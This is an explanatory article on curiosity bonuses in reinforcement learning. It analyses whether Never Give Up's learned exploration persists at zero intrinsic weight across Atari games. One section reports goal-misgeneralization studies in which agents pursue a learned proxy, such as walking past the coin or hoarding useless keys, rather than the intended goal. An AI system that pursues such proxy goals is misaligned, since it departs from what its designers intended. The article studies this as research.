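# Switching off intrinsic reward at test time: does learned exploration persist?

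## Intrinsic reward, value heads and the question of switching curiosity off

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by rewarding it for what it does. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, called the reward. In an Atari game, the state is roughly the picture on the screen, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

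In many games, random play finds some reward early and learning can start from there, but in others it almost never finds any. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) studies the best-known hard case, Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. A common remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, or curiosity bonus, which the agent computes for itself whenever it reaches a state that is new to it. The reward from the task is called the extrinsic reward.

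Designers usually want the bonus only to get the agent to the places where it can score points. After that, only the points matter. Some agents therefore have a weight on the bonus that users can set to zero at test time. Whether the behavior that the bonus shaped then disappears depends on what that weight controls, and understanding this requires knowing how agents store what they have learned.

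### How a critic learns

Agents do not weigh all future reward equally. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it is, so that the quantity to maximize is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen, so the shorter route has a slightly higher value.

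The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The same action in the same state can therefore have quite different values under different policies, and much of what follows depends on this. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q acts greedily.

The part of the agent that estimates these values is the critic. It could wait for the end of each game and add up what came in, but such totals are noisy. Most critics learn by bootstrapping, which means that they move each estimate toward the reward just received plus their own discounted estimate for the next state. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the update is

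$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where η is the step size and $s'$ the next state. Murphy illustrates it with a corridor of three squares, a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. All values start at zero. The first successful trip raises the value of moving forward from the last square to 1 and leaves the rest alone. On the next trip the middle square picks up 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the one after that the first square picks up 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Value seeps backward from the reward, and each estimate rests on the one after it.

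The maximum in the formula also determines the critic's target policy, which is the policy whose value it estimates. The target policy can differ from the policy that gathered the data. Even if the data come from an agent that acts at random, the estimates approach the value of acting greedily.

### One sum, two sources

The usual way to add curiosity is to add it to the reward:

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t$$

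Here $r^e$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^i$ the intrinsic reward and β the intrinsic weight. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, use this form and note that agents typically train on the sum while researchers judge them on $r^e$ alone. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still start from the same sum. They list several ways to compute the intrinsic reward, including a model's error in predicting the next state and the inverse of the number of earlier visits.

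An extra reward can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the game. A bonus of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, for some function Φ of the state, is a known exception that leaves the best policy unchanged. Novelty bonuses do not in general have this form. Many of them fade as the agent gets used to its surroundings, so the total reward drifts back to the task reward even if β stays fixed. But Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that persists may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. The bonus in Never Give Up persists by design, so the total reward matches the task reward only when β is set to zero.

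Suppose a critic trains on the sum and keeps one number per action. Take β = 0.3, and let the value of going through some door be 5. That could be 5 points of future score and no novelty, or 2 points of score and 10 units of novelty, since 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. The critic stores the same number in both cases. Bootstrapping then carries this value back to the corridor that leads to the door, and to the room before the corridor, so the mixture spreads throughout the value function. Changing β in the reward formula after training does nothing, because the network's parameters already encode values learned with the old β. This is why Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that exploratory behavior encoded in the value function "cannot be easily turned off".

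The obvious repair is to keep two accounts. For any fixed policy π, and with the same discount factor for both rewards, expected return is linear in the reward, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi_E(s,a) + \beta\, Q^\pi_I(s,a)$$

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues prove this for any number of reward components in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Burda and colleagues apply the same idea to the values of states. Their network has two value heads, which are outputs that each estimate value for one source of reward. In the door example, the heads would output 2 and 10, and one could change β afterwards and add them up again. The same π appears in both terms, so each head estimates how much of its own kind of reward the agent will receive if it keeps following π.

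### Agents that compare values and agents with an actor

Never Give Up has no policy separate from its action values. It computes Q for every available action and, exploration noise aside, takes the one with the highest value. Changing the action values of such an agent immediately changes its behavior in every state where the change affects which action ranks highest.

Other agents have an actor, a separate network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. During training, when an action turns out better than the critic's estimate for that state, the update makes the action more likely, and when it turns out worse, less likely. After training, deleting the critic would not change how the agent plays.

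The actor's behavior can even conflict with the critic's values. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an actor-critic agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested the agent with an end wall it could walk through. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor walked through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. So we cannot infer what an actor will do from its critic's values, or change what it does by editing the critic after training.

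### Three operations under one name

"Switching curiosity off" can mean any of three things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Some agents learn a policy for β = 0, where β is the weight on intrinsic reward, alongside the curious ones. Never Give Up does this with a single network that takes β as an input and outputs action values Q(x, a, β), where x is the observation and a is the action. Switching curiosity off then means acting greedily on Q(x, a, 0). These values are trained on extrinsic reward alone, and their target policy is greedy for that reward, so the resulting policy is optimized for the task, as far as training succeeded. Curiosity can still affect this policy indirectly, because the curious policies share its network parameters and, in some versions of the agent, supply part of the training data.

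*Reweighting a critic.* Here the critic has learned separate value estimates for extrinsic and intrinsic reward under a curious policy π, and one sets β to 0 only in the rule that picks the action. The agent then maximizes $Q^\pi_E(s,a)$, the extrinsic return expected from taking $a$ now and following π afterwards. But the agent applies the new rule at every step, so its value estimates assume a policy it no longer follows. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their own method. The component values hold for the one policy the agent has learned, and reweighting them does not show what a policy re-optimized for the new weights would do.

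Reweighting is still useful. Murphy sets out a standard theorem that a policy that is greedy with respect to the exact values of π does at least as well as π. Applied to the extrinsic head, this means that reweighting cannot lower the expected extrinsic return below that of the curious policy if the value estimates are exact, which they never quite are in a neural network. The reweighted policy may still fall well short of one trained at β = 0. MacGlashan and colleagues face the same gap in measuring how much each reward component influences an agent's decisions. Ideally they would compare the optimal policy with the component to the optimal policy without it, but that would mean solving the task again for every component. In practice they drop the component's value from the current critic and measure how far one step of improvement moves the action. The ideal measure corresponds to selecting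 a zero-weight policy, and the practical one to reweighting.

If an agent has an actor and an intrinsic value head, the head isn't needed after training, and discarding it doesn't change how the agent plays, because the actor has already learned from both rewards. The Random Network Distillation agent of Burda and colleagues has this design, which is still in use. *TABX* (2026), which presents a simulator for battles between teams of agents, computes each action's advantage (how much better it is than the policy's average in that state) separately for extrinsic and intrinsic reward, then adds the two for the update. The actor learns from the sum, just as the single-number critic did, so getting a policy for the task alone would take further training or a second actor.

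Of these operations, only selecting and reweighting can change behavior. Discarding a value head changes nothing that determines an agent's actions, so if the agent keeps exploring afterward, that is not evidence of a persistent habit.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, and one of its worries is that a behavior learned as a means may outlast the reward that taught it. Langosco and colleagues found a small case in which a means became something like an end. They rewarded agents for opening chests, but never for collecting keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they moved the agents to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. A curiosity bonus does reward the means,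 and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly that can go while the reward is in place. In the paper's three-state example, the agent must pass through an undesirable intermediate state to reach a large prize that it can collect only rarely. If the reward function gives even a twentieth of the prize for being in the intermediate state, the best policy is to stay there forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. Setting β to zero removes such a reward, but may not stop the behavior. The experiment with the keys does not settle whether it would, because the mazes changed and the reward stayed the same, but it does make a leftover habit plausible enough to look for.

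### Two comparisons and a yardstick

One test is to run the same trained agent twice, once with zero weight on the intrinsic reward and once with a high weight. If the two runs differ, the weight affects the agent's behavior. If they do not, there are at least two possible explanations. The curious policy may have influenced the zero-weight policy, or points may be so easy to get in the game that both settings have converged on the same good play. Even a large difference would not show whether the zero-weight policy is free of curiosity's influence or only less affected by it.

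The other comparison is between the zero-weight policy and a never-curious baseline, a comparable agent trained on extrinsic reward alone. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran such a baseline using R2D2, the earlier agent on which they built Never Give Up. They trained it with the same learning rule (Retrace) for the same 35 billion frames of play, but without intrinsic reward. This comparison bears more directly on whether training with curiosity has a lasting effect, but that effect could take several forms. The zero-weight policy may score higher because exploration found rewards that the baseline never saw. It may score lower because of interference, the harm that training for one objective does to another when both use the same parameters. Or it may have a leftover exploration habit in the strict sense, meaning exploration that intrinsic reward caused, that continues at weight zero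 and that does not serve the task.

Most of the published evidence for either comparison comes as scores on Atari games, and since the games count points on very different scales, researchers convert them to human-normalized scores:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A human-normalized score of 0% means no better than random play, and 100% means level with a human reference player. In Pong, random play scores about −20.7 and the human reference 14.6, so R2D2's maximum possible score of 21 is 118%. In Breakout, random play scores about 1.7 and the human 30.5, so R2D2's 837.7 is roughly 2,900%. A few games like Breakout can dominate the mean, so papers tend to report the median over the standard set of 57 games.

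The measure counts only extrinsic reward, so it does not detect exploration that leaves the score unchanged. An agent that inspects two empty rooms on its way to the key without losing points scores the same as one that walks straight there.

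## Never Give Up: one network trained for 32 weights of curiosity

Never Give Up is named for its intrinsic reward, which rewards the agent for exploring throughout training. It trains 32 policies in one network and gives one of them an intrinsic reward weight of zero, so that this policy learns to maximize only the game score.

### The episodic reward

Once the novelty bonus for a state fades, nothing draws the agent back there, even if unexplored rooms lie just beyond it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted a reward that would lead the agent to visit every state it can reach in every episode (one play of the game from start to finish), including states it has seen thousands of times.

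Such a reward needs a notion of "state" that leaves out irrelevant changes on the screen. An embedding network f therefore turns each image x into a short vector f(x). It is trained with a small classifier that predicts, from the vectors of two successive images, which action led from one to the other. Things the agent cannot influence don't help with this prediction, so training does little to make f encode them. Never Give Up tested this in a maze whose walls changed color at random at every step. With the trained embedding, the agent followed each branch to its end and then backtracked. With a random, untrained embedding, it learned to avoid the walls, because hitting one ended the episode, but it did not explore, because stepping back and forth between two squares produced endless novelty.

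The agent stores the vectors in an episodic memory, which is empty at the start of each episode. At every step it looks up the k = 10 stored vectors nearest to the current one, a set called $N_k$, and computes

$$r^{\text{episodic}}_t = \frac{1}{c + \sqrt{S_t}}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{y \in N_k} K(y, f(x_t)), \qquad K(y,z) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + d^2(y,z)/d_m^2}$$

Here d is the distance between two vectors, $d_m^2$ is a running average of the squared distance to the neighbors, and ε and c are small constants. K is 1 for an exact match and falls toward 0 with distance. The sum $S_t$ is therefore a soft count of earlier visits, and the reward is roughly one over its square root.

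With ε = c = 0.001, if all ten neighbors lie at the typical distance, each adds about 0.001 to the sum and the reward is about 10. If all ten match the current state exactly, the sum is 10 and the reward is 1/√10, or about 0.32, which is its minimum. The algorithm's cutoff, which sets the reward to zero when the denominator exceeds 8, never applies because the denominator stays below 3.2 with ten neighbors.

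### Scaling by long-term novelty

A second factor measures how unfamiliar an image is over the whole of training. It uses random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the outputs of another network that has fixed random parameters. The prediction error is large for images unlike those the agent has seen before. The agent expresses the error as $\alpha_t$, which is 1 for an average error and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above it, and then multiplies:

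$$r^i_t = r^{\text{episodic}}_t \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}$$

An image with an error two standard deviations above average thus triples the episodic reward, while one with a below-average error leaves it unchanged because the factor cannot drop below 1.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the follow-up from largely the same group, describes episodic novelty as vanishing rapidly within an episode and long-term novelty as vanishing slowly over training. Emptying the episodic memory before each new episode restores the episodic part to full strength. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) found the same contrast on tasks from MiniHack, a family of dungeon games. The bonus based on all past experience eventually vanished, so adding it to an episodic bonus did little, and the paper suggests multiplying the two instead. A plain product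 shrinks along with its long-term factor, but Never Give Up prevents this by never letting that factor fall below 1.

With the highest weight the agent uses, 0.3, every step adds at least 0.3 × 0.32 ≈ 0.095 to the reward, even in a thoroughly familiar room. At a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of such steps is worth about 9.5, which the agent loses when the episode ends. This may help explain why the agent learned to stay alive in Breakout when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained it on the intrinsic reward alone, without the game score. It scored 383 points, more than twelve times the human reference score.

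Researchers have continued to design bonuses that reset each episode. The one in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) rewards states that are many steps away from every state visited so far in the episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examines two others, E3B and NovelD, and points out that neither has the form that would guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

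### Why one mixed policy stays curious

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also trained a version with only one policy, using the sum of game score and 0.3 times this intrinsic reward. Because the reward never fades, they write, "the learned policy will always be partially driven by it". In Pong, this version ended at −9.4, while R2D2, which has no intrinsic reward, reached 21. In Q*bert, it scored 685,000 to R2D2's 409,000. So a permanent bonus does not hurt in every game, but it can ruin play where exploring conflicts with scoring.

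Independent work from the time supports their statement that exploration encoded in the value function cannot easily be turned off. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, observe that a bonus for reaching new areas "persists in the estimate of Q", so agents over-explore and may oscillate between neighboring states. To address this, they learn separate value functions for the task and for exploration, and combine them only when choosing an action.

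The weight could also be lowered gradually during training, as Caron and colleagues do in their version of the summed reward. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues mention adapting β as future work. Lowering the weight would let the agent become fully exploitative once exploring stopped helping, but the rate would have to match how fast the agent learns to score. Never Give Up avoids this problem by learning the curious and task-only policies at the same time.

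### One network, 32 objectives

The architecture borrows from *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015). A standard value function estimates how good a state is for one goal. Schaul and colleagues made the goal an input, so a single network estimates how good state s is for reaching goal g, and what it learns about one goal can help with another. In one test, a network learned only about goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and its value estimates were good enough to reach goals in the fourth.

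In Never Give Up the intrinsic weight takes the place of the goal. For each policy index j from 0 to 31, the network learns to estimate the best achievable total of $r^e + \beta_j r^i$, and acting greedily on Q(x, a, 0) turns exploration off. The weights are

$$\beta_0 = 0, \qquad \beta_{31} = 0.3, \qquad \beta_j = 0.3\,\sigma\!\left(10\,\frac{2j-30}{30}\right) \text{ otherwise}$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. This bunches the weights at the two ends. The policy at index 1 has a weight of only about 0.00003, the one at index 15 has 0.15, and about a third of the policies lie within 0.01 of each extreme.

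Instead of these numbers, the network receives a one-hot vector, a list of 32 entries with a 1 at the policy index and zeros elsewhere. It therefore could not estimate values for a thirty-third weight, whereas Schaul and colleagues' network could for an unseen goal. Index 0 gives a policy for the task alone only because the agent has trained at that index.

In principle, two policies would be enough, one with a curiosity weight of zero and one with a nonzero weight. The authors chose a larger family because the two extremes may behave very differently, and they expected a smooth series of policies in between to make training more efficient.

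### How the agent trains

During training, 256 copies of the agent play separate games. Each has a policy index and follows the corresponding policy, except for some random actions. The copies send their experience to a shared store called a replay buffer, in sequences of 80 steps, along with the index and the intrinsic rewards. A central learner draws sequences from the buffer and updates the network.

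Badia and colleagues later criticized this arrangement because it collects the same amount of experience with every policy, whether or not that policy contributes to learning. By default, each policy also trains only on sequences produced under its own index. Any comparison with R2D2 is therefore affected by a difference in training data: the zero-weight policy learns from about 1.1 billion frames, a thirty-second of the total, whereas R2D2 learns the task from all 35 billion.

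Training fewer policies usually made the agent worse, even though each policy had a much larger share of the experience. With only 2 or 8 policies, the agent scored zero in Pitfall!, where the full version averaged 8,400, and about 40,000 in Private Eye, where the full version got 100,000. Montezuma's Revenge was an exception, as the version with 2 policies did slightly better than the full one.

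### What changes at index 0 and what stays

| | Index 0 | Index 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic weight | 0 | 0.3 |
| Discount factor | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| Source of training data (default) | games played at index 0 | games played at index 31 |
| Network parameters, including the recurrent core | shared | shared |
| Previous step's intrinsic reward as an input | yes | yes |
| Random actions during evaluation | 1% | 1% |

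Never Give Up also varies the discount factor across the family. The zero-weight policy has the highest one, to bring it as close as possible to maximizing the undiscounted score. The curious policies can use a shorter horizon because the intrinsic reward arrives at every step. A reward 300 steps away keeps 41% of its value at index 0 and 5% at index 31. In a game with distant rewards, the zero-weight policy might do better simply because it gives those rewards more weight, so a difference in score between the two ends of the family is not purely an effect of curiosity.

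The parameters are the same at every index. The layers that process the image do not receive the index, so they produce the same output for the same image whichever policy is playing. A recurrent core follows them and carries a summary of the episode from one step to the next. The core receives the index as an input, so the summary will differ between indices, but the rule for forming it comes from training on all 32 objectives.

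The intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already visited in the episode, which the current image does not show. Two identical images can come with different rewards, so a network that receives only the image cannot predict them. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore gave the network the previous step's intrinsic reward as an input, along with a memory of the episode. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) goes further by giving the agent the statistics used to compute the bonus, which makes the reward predictable from the input.

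At index 0 the agent no longer tries to maximize novelty, but during evaluation it still computes the intrinsic reward and feeds it to the network at the next step. The zero-weight policy therefore receives a signal of how new its surroundings are. This signal could help with the task, for instance by letting the agent detect that it has gone in a circle. It could also trigger exploratory behavior that the shared layers learned at other indices. The paper's ablations (runs with one component changed or removed) do not include a version without this input, so the results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

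### Shared data or shared weights?

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested whether experience from other policies helps. They define the cross mixture ratio as the proportion of a policy's training data that comes from other policies. They compared the default ratio of 0 with 0.5 on eight games, with three runs each.

Sharing data slightly lowered the average on the three hard exploration games. The score fell from 8,400 to 5,100 in Pitfall! and from 100,000 to 58,800 in Private Eye, but rose from 10,400 to 12,000 in Montezuma's Revenge. The drop in Private Eye is less dramatic than it looks, because beyond 40,000 points the game has only two large rewards left, of about 30,000 each. On the five games with frequent rewards, the differences were within the error bars. The authors infer that the network's ability to act differently at different curiosity weights comes mostly from its shared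 parameters and less from shared data.

The experiment supports a weaker claim than that, because data from other policies may carry useful information and still be hard to learn from. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained groups of ten agents that shared all their data but no network layers. In most of 55 Atari games, the individual members did worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of data. To find out why, they trained two agents on identical batches, with one agent producing 90% of the data and the other 10%. The agent that produced 10% did much worse. But they also found signs that the wider coverage of a diverse group's data was highly beneficial. A similar benefit and harm could nearly cancel out at a cross mixture ratio of 0.5. Their results do agree with the other half of the inference, since sharing more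 layers improved the individual members in the four games where they varied the number of shared layers.

When agents have separate networks, sharing data can help more than varying their curiosity weights. In *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL*, Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues (2025) gave several pursuers in a game of tag a simplified version of the Never Give Up reward and a separate value network each. Pooling their experience in one replay buffer gave the best results. Assigning them different weights on this reward (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4) did no better than a common weight of 0.1. This was one small game, and the best-performing pursuers all had the same weight, so each pursuer's data was more relevant to the others than data from 32 different policies would be.

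The default version of Never Give Up uses a ratio of 0, so the zero-weight policy trains only on games it played itself. The curious policies can influence it only through the shared network parameters and, to a lesser extent, through the intrinsic reward it receives as input, which is computed with an embedding network trained on all the policies' data.

In a game like Pitfall!, the agent crosses 14 rooms before it receives any reward. Until it has seen a reward, the correct value of every action at index 0 is zero, which gives the zero-weight policy no basis for choosing between actions. One possible explanation for how it finds its first points is that the curious policies find them first. Their objective includes the game score, so the shared parameters may also raise the estimates for the same places at index 0. Another is that the zero-weight policy explores because the others do. A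 network that has learned strong preferences at 31 indices may well produce similar ones at index 0 until training corrects them.

Under the second possibility, curiosity would still affect the agent's behaviour at weight zero, at least for a while. Training at index 0 pushes the values of equally useful actions closer together, but a greedy agent picks the highest-valued action even when the difference is small. An inherited preference for unvisited rooms could therefore last a long time in parts of a game where nothing the agent does affects the score.

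Sharing parameters can also hurt the task policy. Never Give Up states that its method assumes the policies for exploring and scoring are similar enough for one network to represent both, and it names Surround and Ice Hockey as games where the two goals are almost adversarial. Curiosity could therefore persist at index 0 through the shared parameters, and either help or hurt the score. Comparing index 0 with index 31 and with R2D2 on each game tests how much of it persists.

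## Never Give Up with the intrinsic weight at zero: results on 57 Atari games

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained Never Give Up on each of the 57 games, then scored the trained agent with the intrinsic weight at zero (index 0) and at 0.3 (index 31), the two ends of its family of policies. They also report scores for R2D2 (Retrace), a baseline trained without intrinsic reward. Each score is the average of three training runs of 35 billion frames. For every game, we can therefore compare the zero-weight policy with both the 0.3-weight policy and R2D2.

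The nine games below show five ways these gaps combine. The random-play scores in the last column come from Badia and colleagues.

| Pattern | Game | Weight 0 | Weight 0.3 | Never-curious baseline | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | Q*bert | 451,900 | 449,000 | 398,600 | 164 |
| The switch works | Pong | 19.6 | −9.7 | 20.9 | −20.7 |
| | Boxing | 99.7 | 3.8 | 100 | 0.1 |
| A deficit remains at zero | Robotank | 9.1 | 24.9 | 142.4 | 2.2 |
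| | Ice Hockey | −4.1 | −0.5 | 85.1 | −11.2 |
| | Surround | −9.6 | −7.3 | 9.8 | −10.0 |
| A gain remains at zero | Pitfall! | 7,800 | 1,300 | −5.2 | −229 |
| | Private Eye | 100,000 | 65,600 | 31,500 | 25 |
| Zero is worse than curious | Montezuma's Revenge | 10,400 | 16,800 | 2,300 | 0 |

### Where the weight matters and where it does not

Pong gives the clearest evidence that the index changes the policy's behavior. Moving from index 31 to index 0 raises the score by 29 points on a scale from −21 to 21. The curious policy at index 31 scores −9.7, very close to the −9.4 of the version with a single policy trained on the mixed reward, so sharing a network with 31 other policies did not make it noticeably less curious. The change is larger in Boxing, from a near-even fight to a near-perfect win.

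The policies at the two ends of the family also differ in their discount factor, but that can hardly explain the Pong result. A point 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 and 86% at 0.997, and either is plenty for an agent to learn to pursue it.

Even in Pong, the zero-weight policy is slightly worse than the baseline. When Badia and colleagues later reran both agents, Never Give Up scored 19.85 ± 0.31 and R2D2 (Retrace) scored 20.95 ± 0.01. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the zero-weight policy concedes about one more point per game than the baseline. The difference might come from leftover exploration or from training on a thirty-second of the data.

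In Q*bert, scores in the two settings differ by less than 1%. The player hops around a pyramid to recolor its cubes, and finishing one pyramid brings up the next, so a policy rewarded for novelty and one rewarded for points presumably behave similarly. The version with a single mixed policy also did well in this game. The similar scores suggest that Q*bert is a poor game for testing the switch, rather than that the switch is broken.

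Pitfall! and Private Eye show the result that the designers hoped for. In Pitfall!, the baseline has learned only to avoid the penalties that random play runs into. The zero-weight policy scores 7,800 (8,400 elsewhere in the paper), about six times as much as the curious policy in the same network. Here we can infer something about behavior from the score, because the first treasure lies several rooms from the start and an agent cannot earn it by standing still. The zero-weight policy has therefore kept a route to the treasure that was learned with the help of curiosity. That route serves the task, so it is not a leftover exploration habit. In Private Eye, the zero-weight policy leads the curious one by 34,400 points, roughly the value of one of the two large rewards that remain late in that game.

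Montezuma's Revenge is the exception. The zero-weight policy far outscores the baseline, so the game could equally be listed under "a gain remains", but the policy with a positive intrinsic weight scores even higher.

### How common the deficits are

Nine games chosen as illustrations don't show how often each outcome occurs. Later runs by Badia and colleagues cover all 57 games, and their table gives a margin of error for each average. The Never Give Up column doesn't state the intrinsic weight, but it was probably zero, because the agent's stated goal is the highest score under the exploitative policy, and the entries for Boxing (99.7) and Private Eye (100,314) match the earlier scores at weight zero and are far from those at 0.3.

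A game counts as a deficit here if Never Give Up scores below R2D2 (Retrace) by more than 10% of R2D2's lead over random play and by more than the sum of the two margins of error. A gain is the reverse. By this rule there are 20 deficits, 5 gains (Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Frostbite and Kangaroo) and 32 games with no clear difference. Q*bert, Pong and Boxing are among the 32 because the rule doesn't involve the curious policy.

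Raising the cutoff from 10% to 20% reduces the number of deficits to 14 and leaves the 5 gains unchanged. In seven games the zero-weight policy keeps less than half of the baseline's lead over random play, and in Skiing it scores below random play.

The results also depend on the choice of baseline. The same table includes ordinary R2D2, which differs from R2D2 (Retrace) only in its learning rule. In Frostbite, R2D2 (Retrace) scores 12,290, ordinary R2D2 446,703 and Never Give Up 284,044. The apparent gain from curiosity in Frostbite is thus smaller than the effect of changing the learning rule, and it disappears if ordinary R2D2 is the baseline. So do the deficits in Skiing, Tennis, Bowling and Berzerk. Sixteen deficits and 4 gains hold against both agents trained without curiosity.

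The summary figures show none of this. Never Give Up has a median human-normalized score of 1,360% and beats the human reference player in 51 games, while R2D2 (Retrace) has a median of 1,458% and beats the reference player in 52. From these numbers alone, training with curiosity appears to have made little difference once the weight was zero.

### Why a policy without curiosity might play badly

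Researchers already knew that a bonus could lower the score in games where exploration is not the difficulty. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) kept one learning algorithm, Rainbow, and varied only the bonus. In these games, agents with a bonus sometimes scored below an agent that explores only by making occasional random moves. A later version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods In The Arcade Learning Environment*, found that bonuses could still lower the score after their settings were tuned for these games.

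The loss in those experiments is easy to explain because the policy being tested was trained to collect the bonus. Never Give Up's zero-weight policy was never trained to collect it, so its deficits need a different explanation.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues blame interference between the exploring and scoring policies, which are "almost adversarial" in some games. They add that the single network can be unstable and fail to learn some of its 32 value functions even in simple environments, especially when the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in both size and frequency.

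The scores across the 57 games fit this suggestion about size rather well. In twelve games, R2D2 (Retrace) ends with a positive score below 1,000, and most of these games, like Ice Hockey and Tennis, award points one at a time. Under the 10% rule, ten of the twelve count as deficits, compared with ten of the other 45 games. The twelve include Surround, Robotank, Ice Hockey and Double Dunk, where the zero-weight policy keeps less than 15% of the baseline's lead over random play.

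The arithmetic of the bonus makes it easy to see why small rewards might be vulnerable. Eleven steps of the minimum bonus at index 31, about 0.095 each, are worth more to the curious policy than a goal in Ice Hockey. The shared layers have to support accurate estimates of that steady income at one index, and of the value of a rare single point at another. In a game that pays thousands of points at a time, the same errors would matter much less. (A total score is only a rough guide to the size of individual rewards, and the cutoff of 1,000 is a choice made after looking at the data, so this is a pattern worth testing and not a result.)

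Pong and Boxing are the two exceptions among the twelve. Both games score in single points, and their curious policies play badly, so exploring and scoring clearly conflict there too. Yet at weight zero the agent plays both almost perfectly, so conflict between the two goals can't be enough by itself to cause a deficit. Perhaps the games must also be hard enough to learn that interference during training does lasting damage, though the scores don't confirm this.

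The zero-weight policy had much less data than the baseline, so too little training may well explain some of its milder deficits, such as those on Enduro (2,095 against 2,373) and Freeway (28.7 against 33.5). It is a poor explanation for Surround, where using separate networks for the two rewards later fixed the failure.

### Would leftover curiosity produce these scores?

In three of the nine games in the full table (Robotank, Ice Hockey and Surround), the curious policy scores higher than the zero-weight one. This is a reason to doubt that a deficit at weight zero means the agent is still exploring when it should be scoring.

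The low scores at index 0 look more like the result of a policy that never learned the game properly than a weaker version of curiosity's effect at index 31. If leftover curiosity were lowering the score at index 0, the full intrinsic weight at index 31 should lower it further, as it does in Pong. But from index 0 to index 31, the score rises from 9.1 to 24.9 in Robotank, by 3.6 points in Ice Hockey and by 2.3 in Surround. The policy at index 31 may do better in these games because it at least had a frequent reward to learn from.

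One weakness of this argument is that a habit can do more harm when separated from its purpose. A curious policy that avoids danger to keep exploring may survive longer than a zero-weight policy that still wanders but lacks that caution. The gaps in Ice Hockey and Surround are also small. Still, anyone who attributes these deficits to persistent curiosity has to explain why more curiosity helps.

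Curiosity also helps in Montezuma's Revenge, where Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point to long-term credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a much later reward. The way bootstrapping works suggests a mechanism. The zero-weight policy has to learn the value of a distant key or door by passing it back through hundreds of steps with no reward in between. The curious policy also receives rewards for novelty along the way, so each stretch of the route has a value of its own and small errors in the distant estimate matter less.

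If anything, the discount factors make this result more surprising, because index 0 has the longer horizon and should be better able to pursue distant rewards. But a longer horizon can also make learning less stable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the intrinsic reward.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the supposed advantage of the curious policy could easily be luck, since there were three runs per setting. In later runs by Badia and colleagues, Never Give Up averaged 19,094, higher than both earlier scores, with a margin of error of 12,628. That margin is about twice the 6,400 points that separated the earlier scores. The advantage over the never-curious baseline is better supported because it appears in both sets of runs.

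### One score, several behaviors

In Surround, two players steer growing trails around a closed field, and each tries to trap the other. The zero-weight policy scores −9.6, which means it loses nearly every round, but the score doesn't show why. The network might have learned nothing useful. The policy might have inherited a tendency to seek new configurations and get trapped along the way. It might even have learned to lose.

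That last idea has some support in the appendix to *Agent57*, where Badia and colleagues conjecture that the exploratory policy gives up a point to restart and see more varied screens. In the main text they explain the game differently, saying that trapping the opponent sends the player back to the starting position, whereas wandering about without trapping anyone keeps producing new states. Both explanations predict a very low score, but a curious player would try to end rounds under the first and prolong them under the second.

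The length of each round would help to separate these explanations. If the zero-weight policy lost much faster than random play, or lasted much longer, that would suggest it had picked up one of these strategies from the policies trained with a positive intrinsic weight. If its rounds looked like those of random play in every respect, failed learning would be the better explanation. Badia and colleagues describe Never Give Up's performance in Surround as similar to a random policy, but the comparison they report is of scores.

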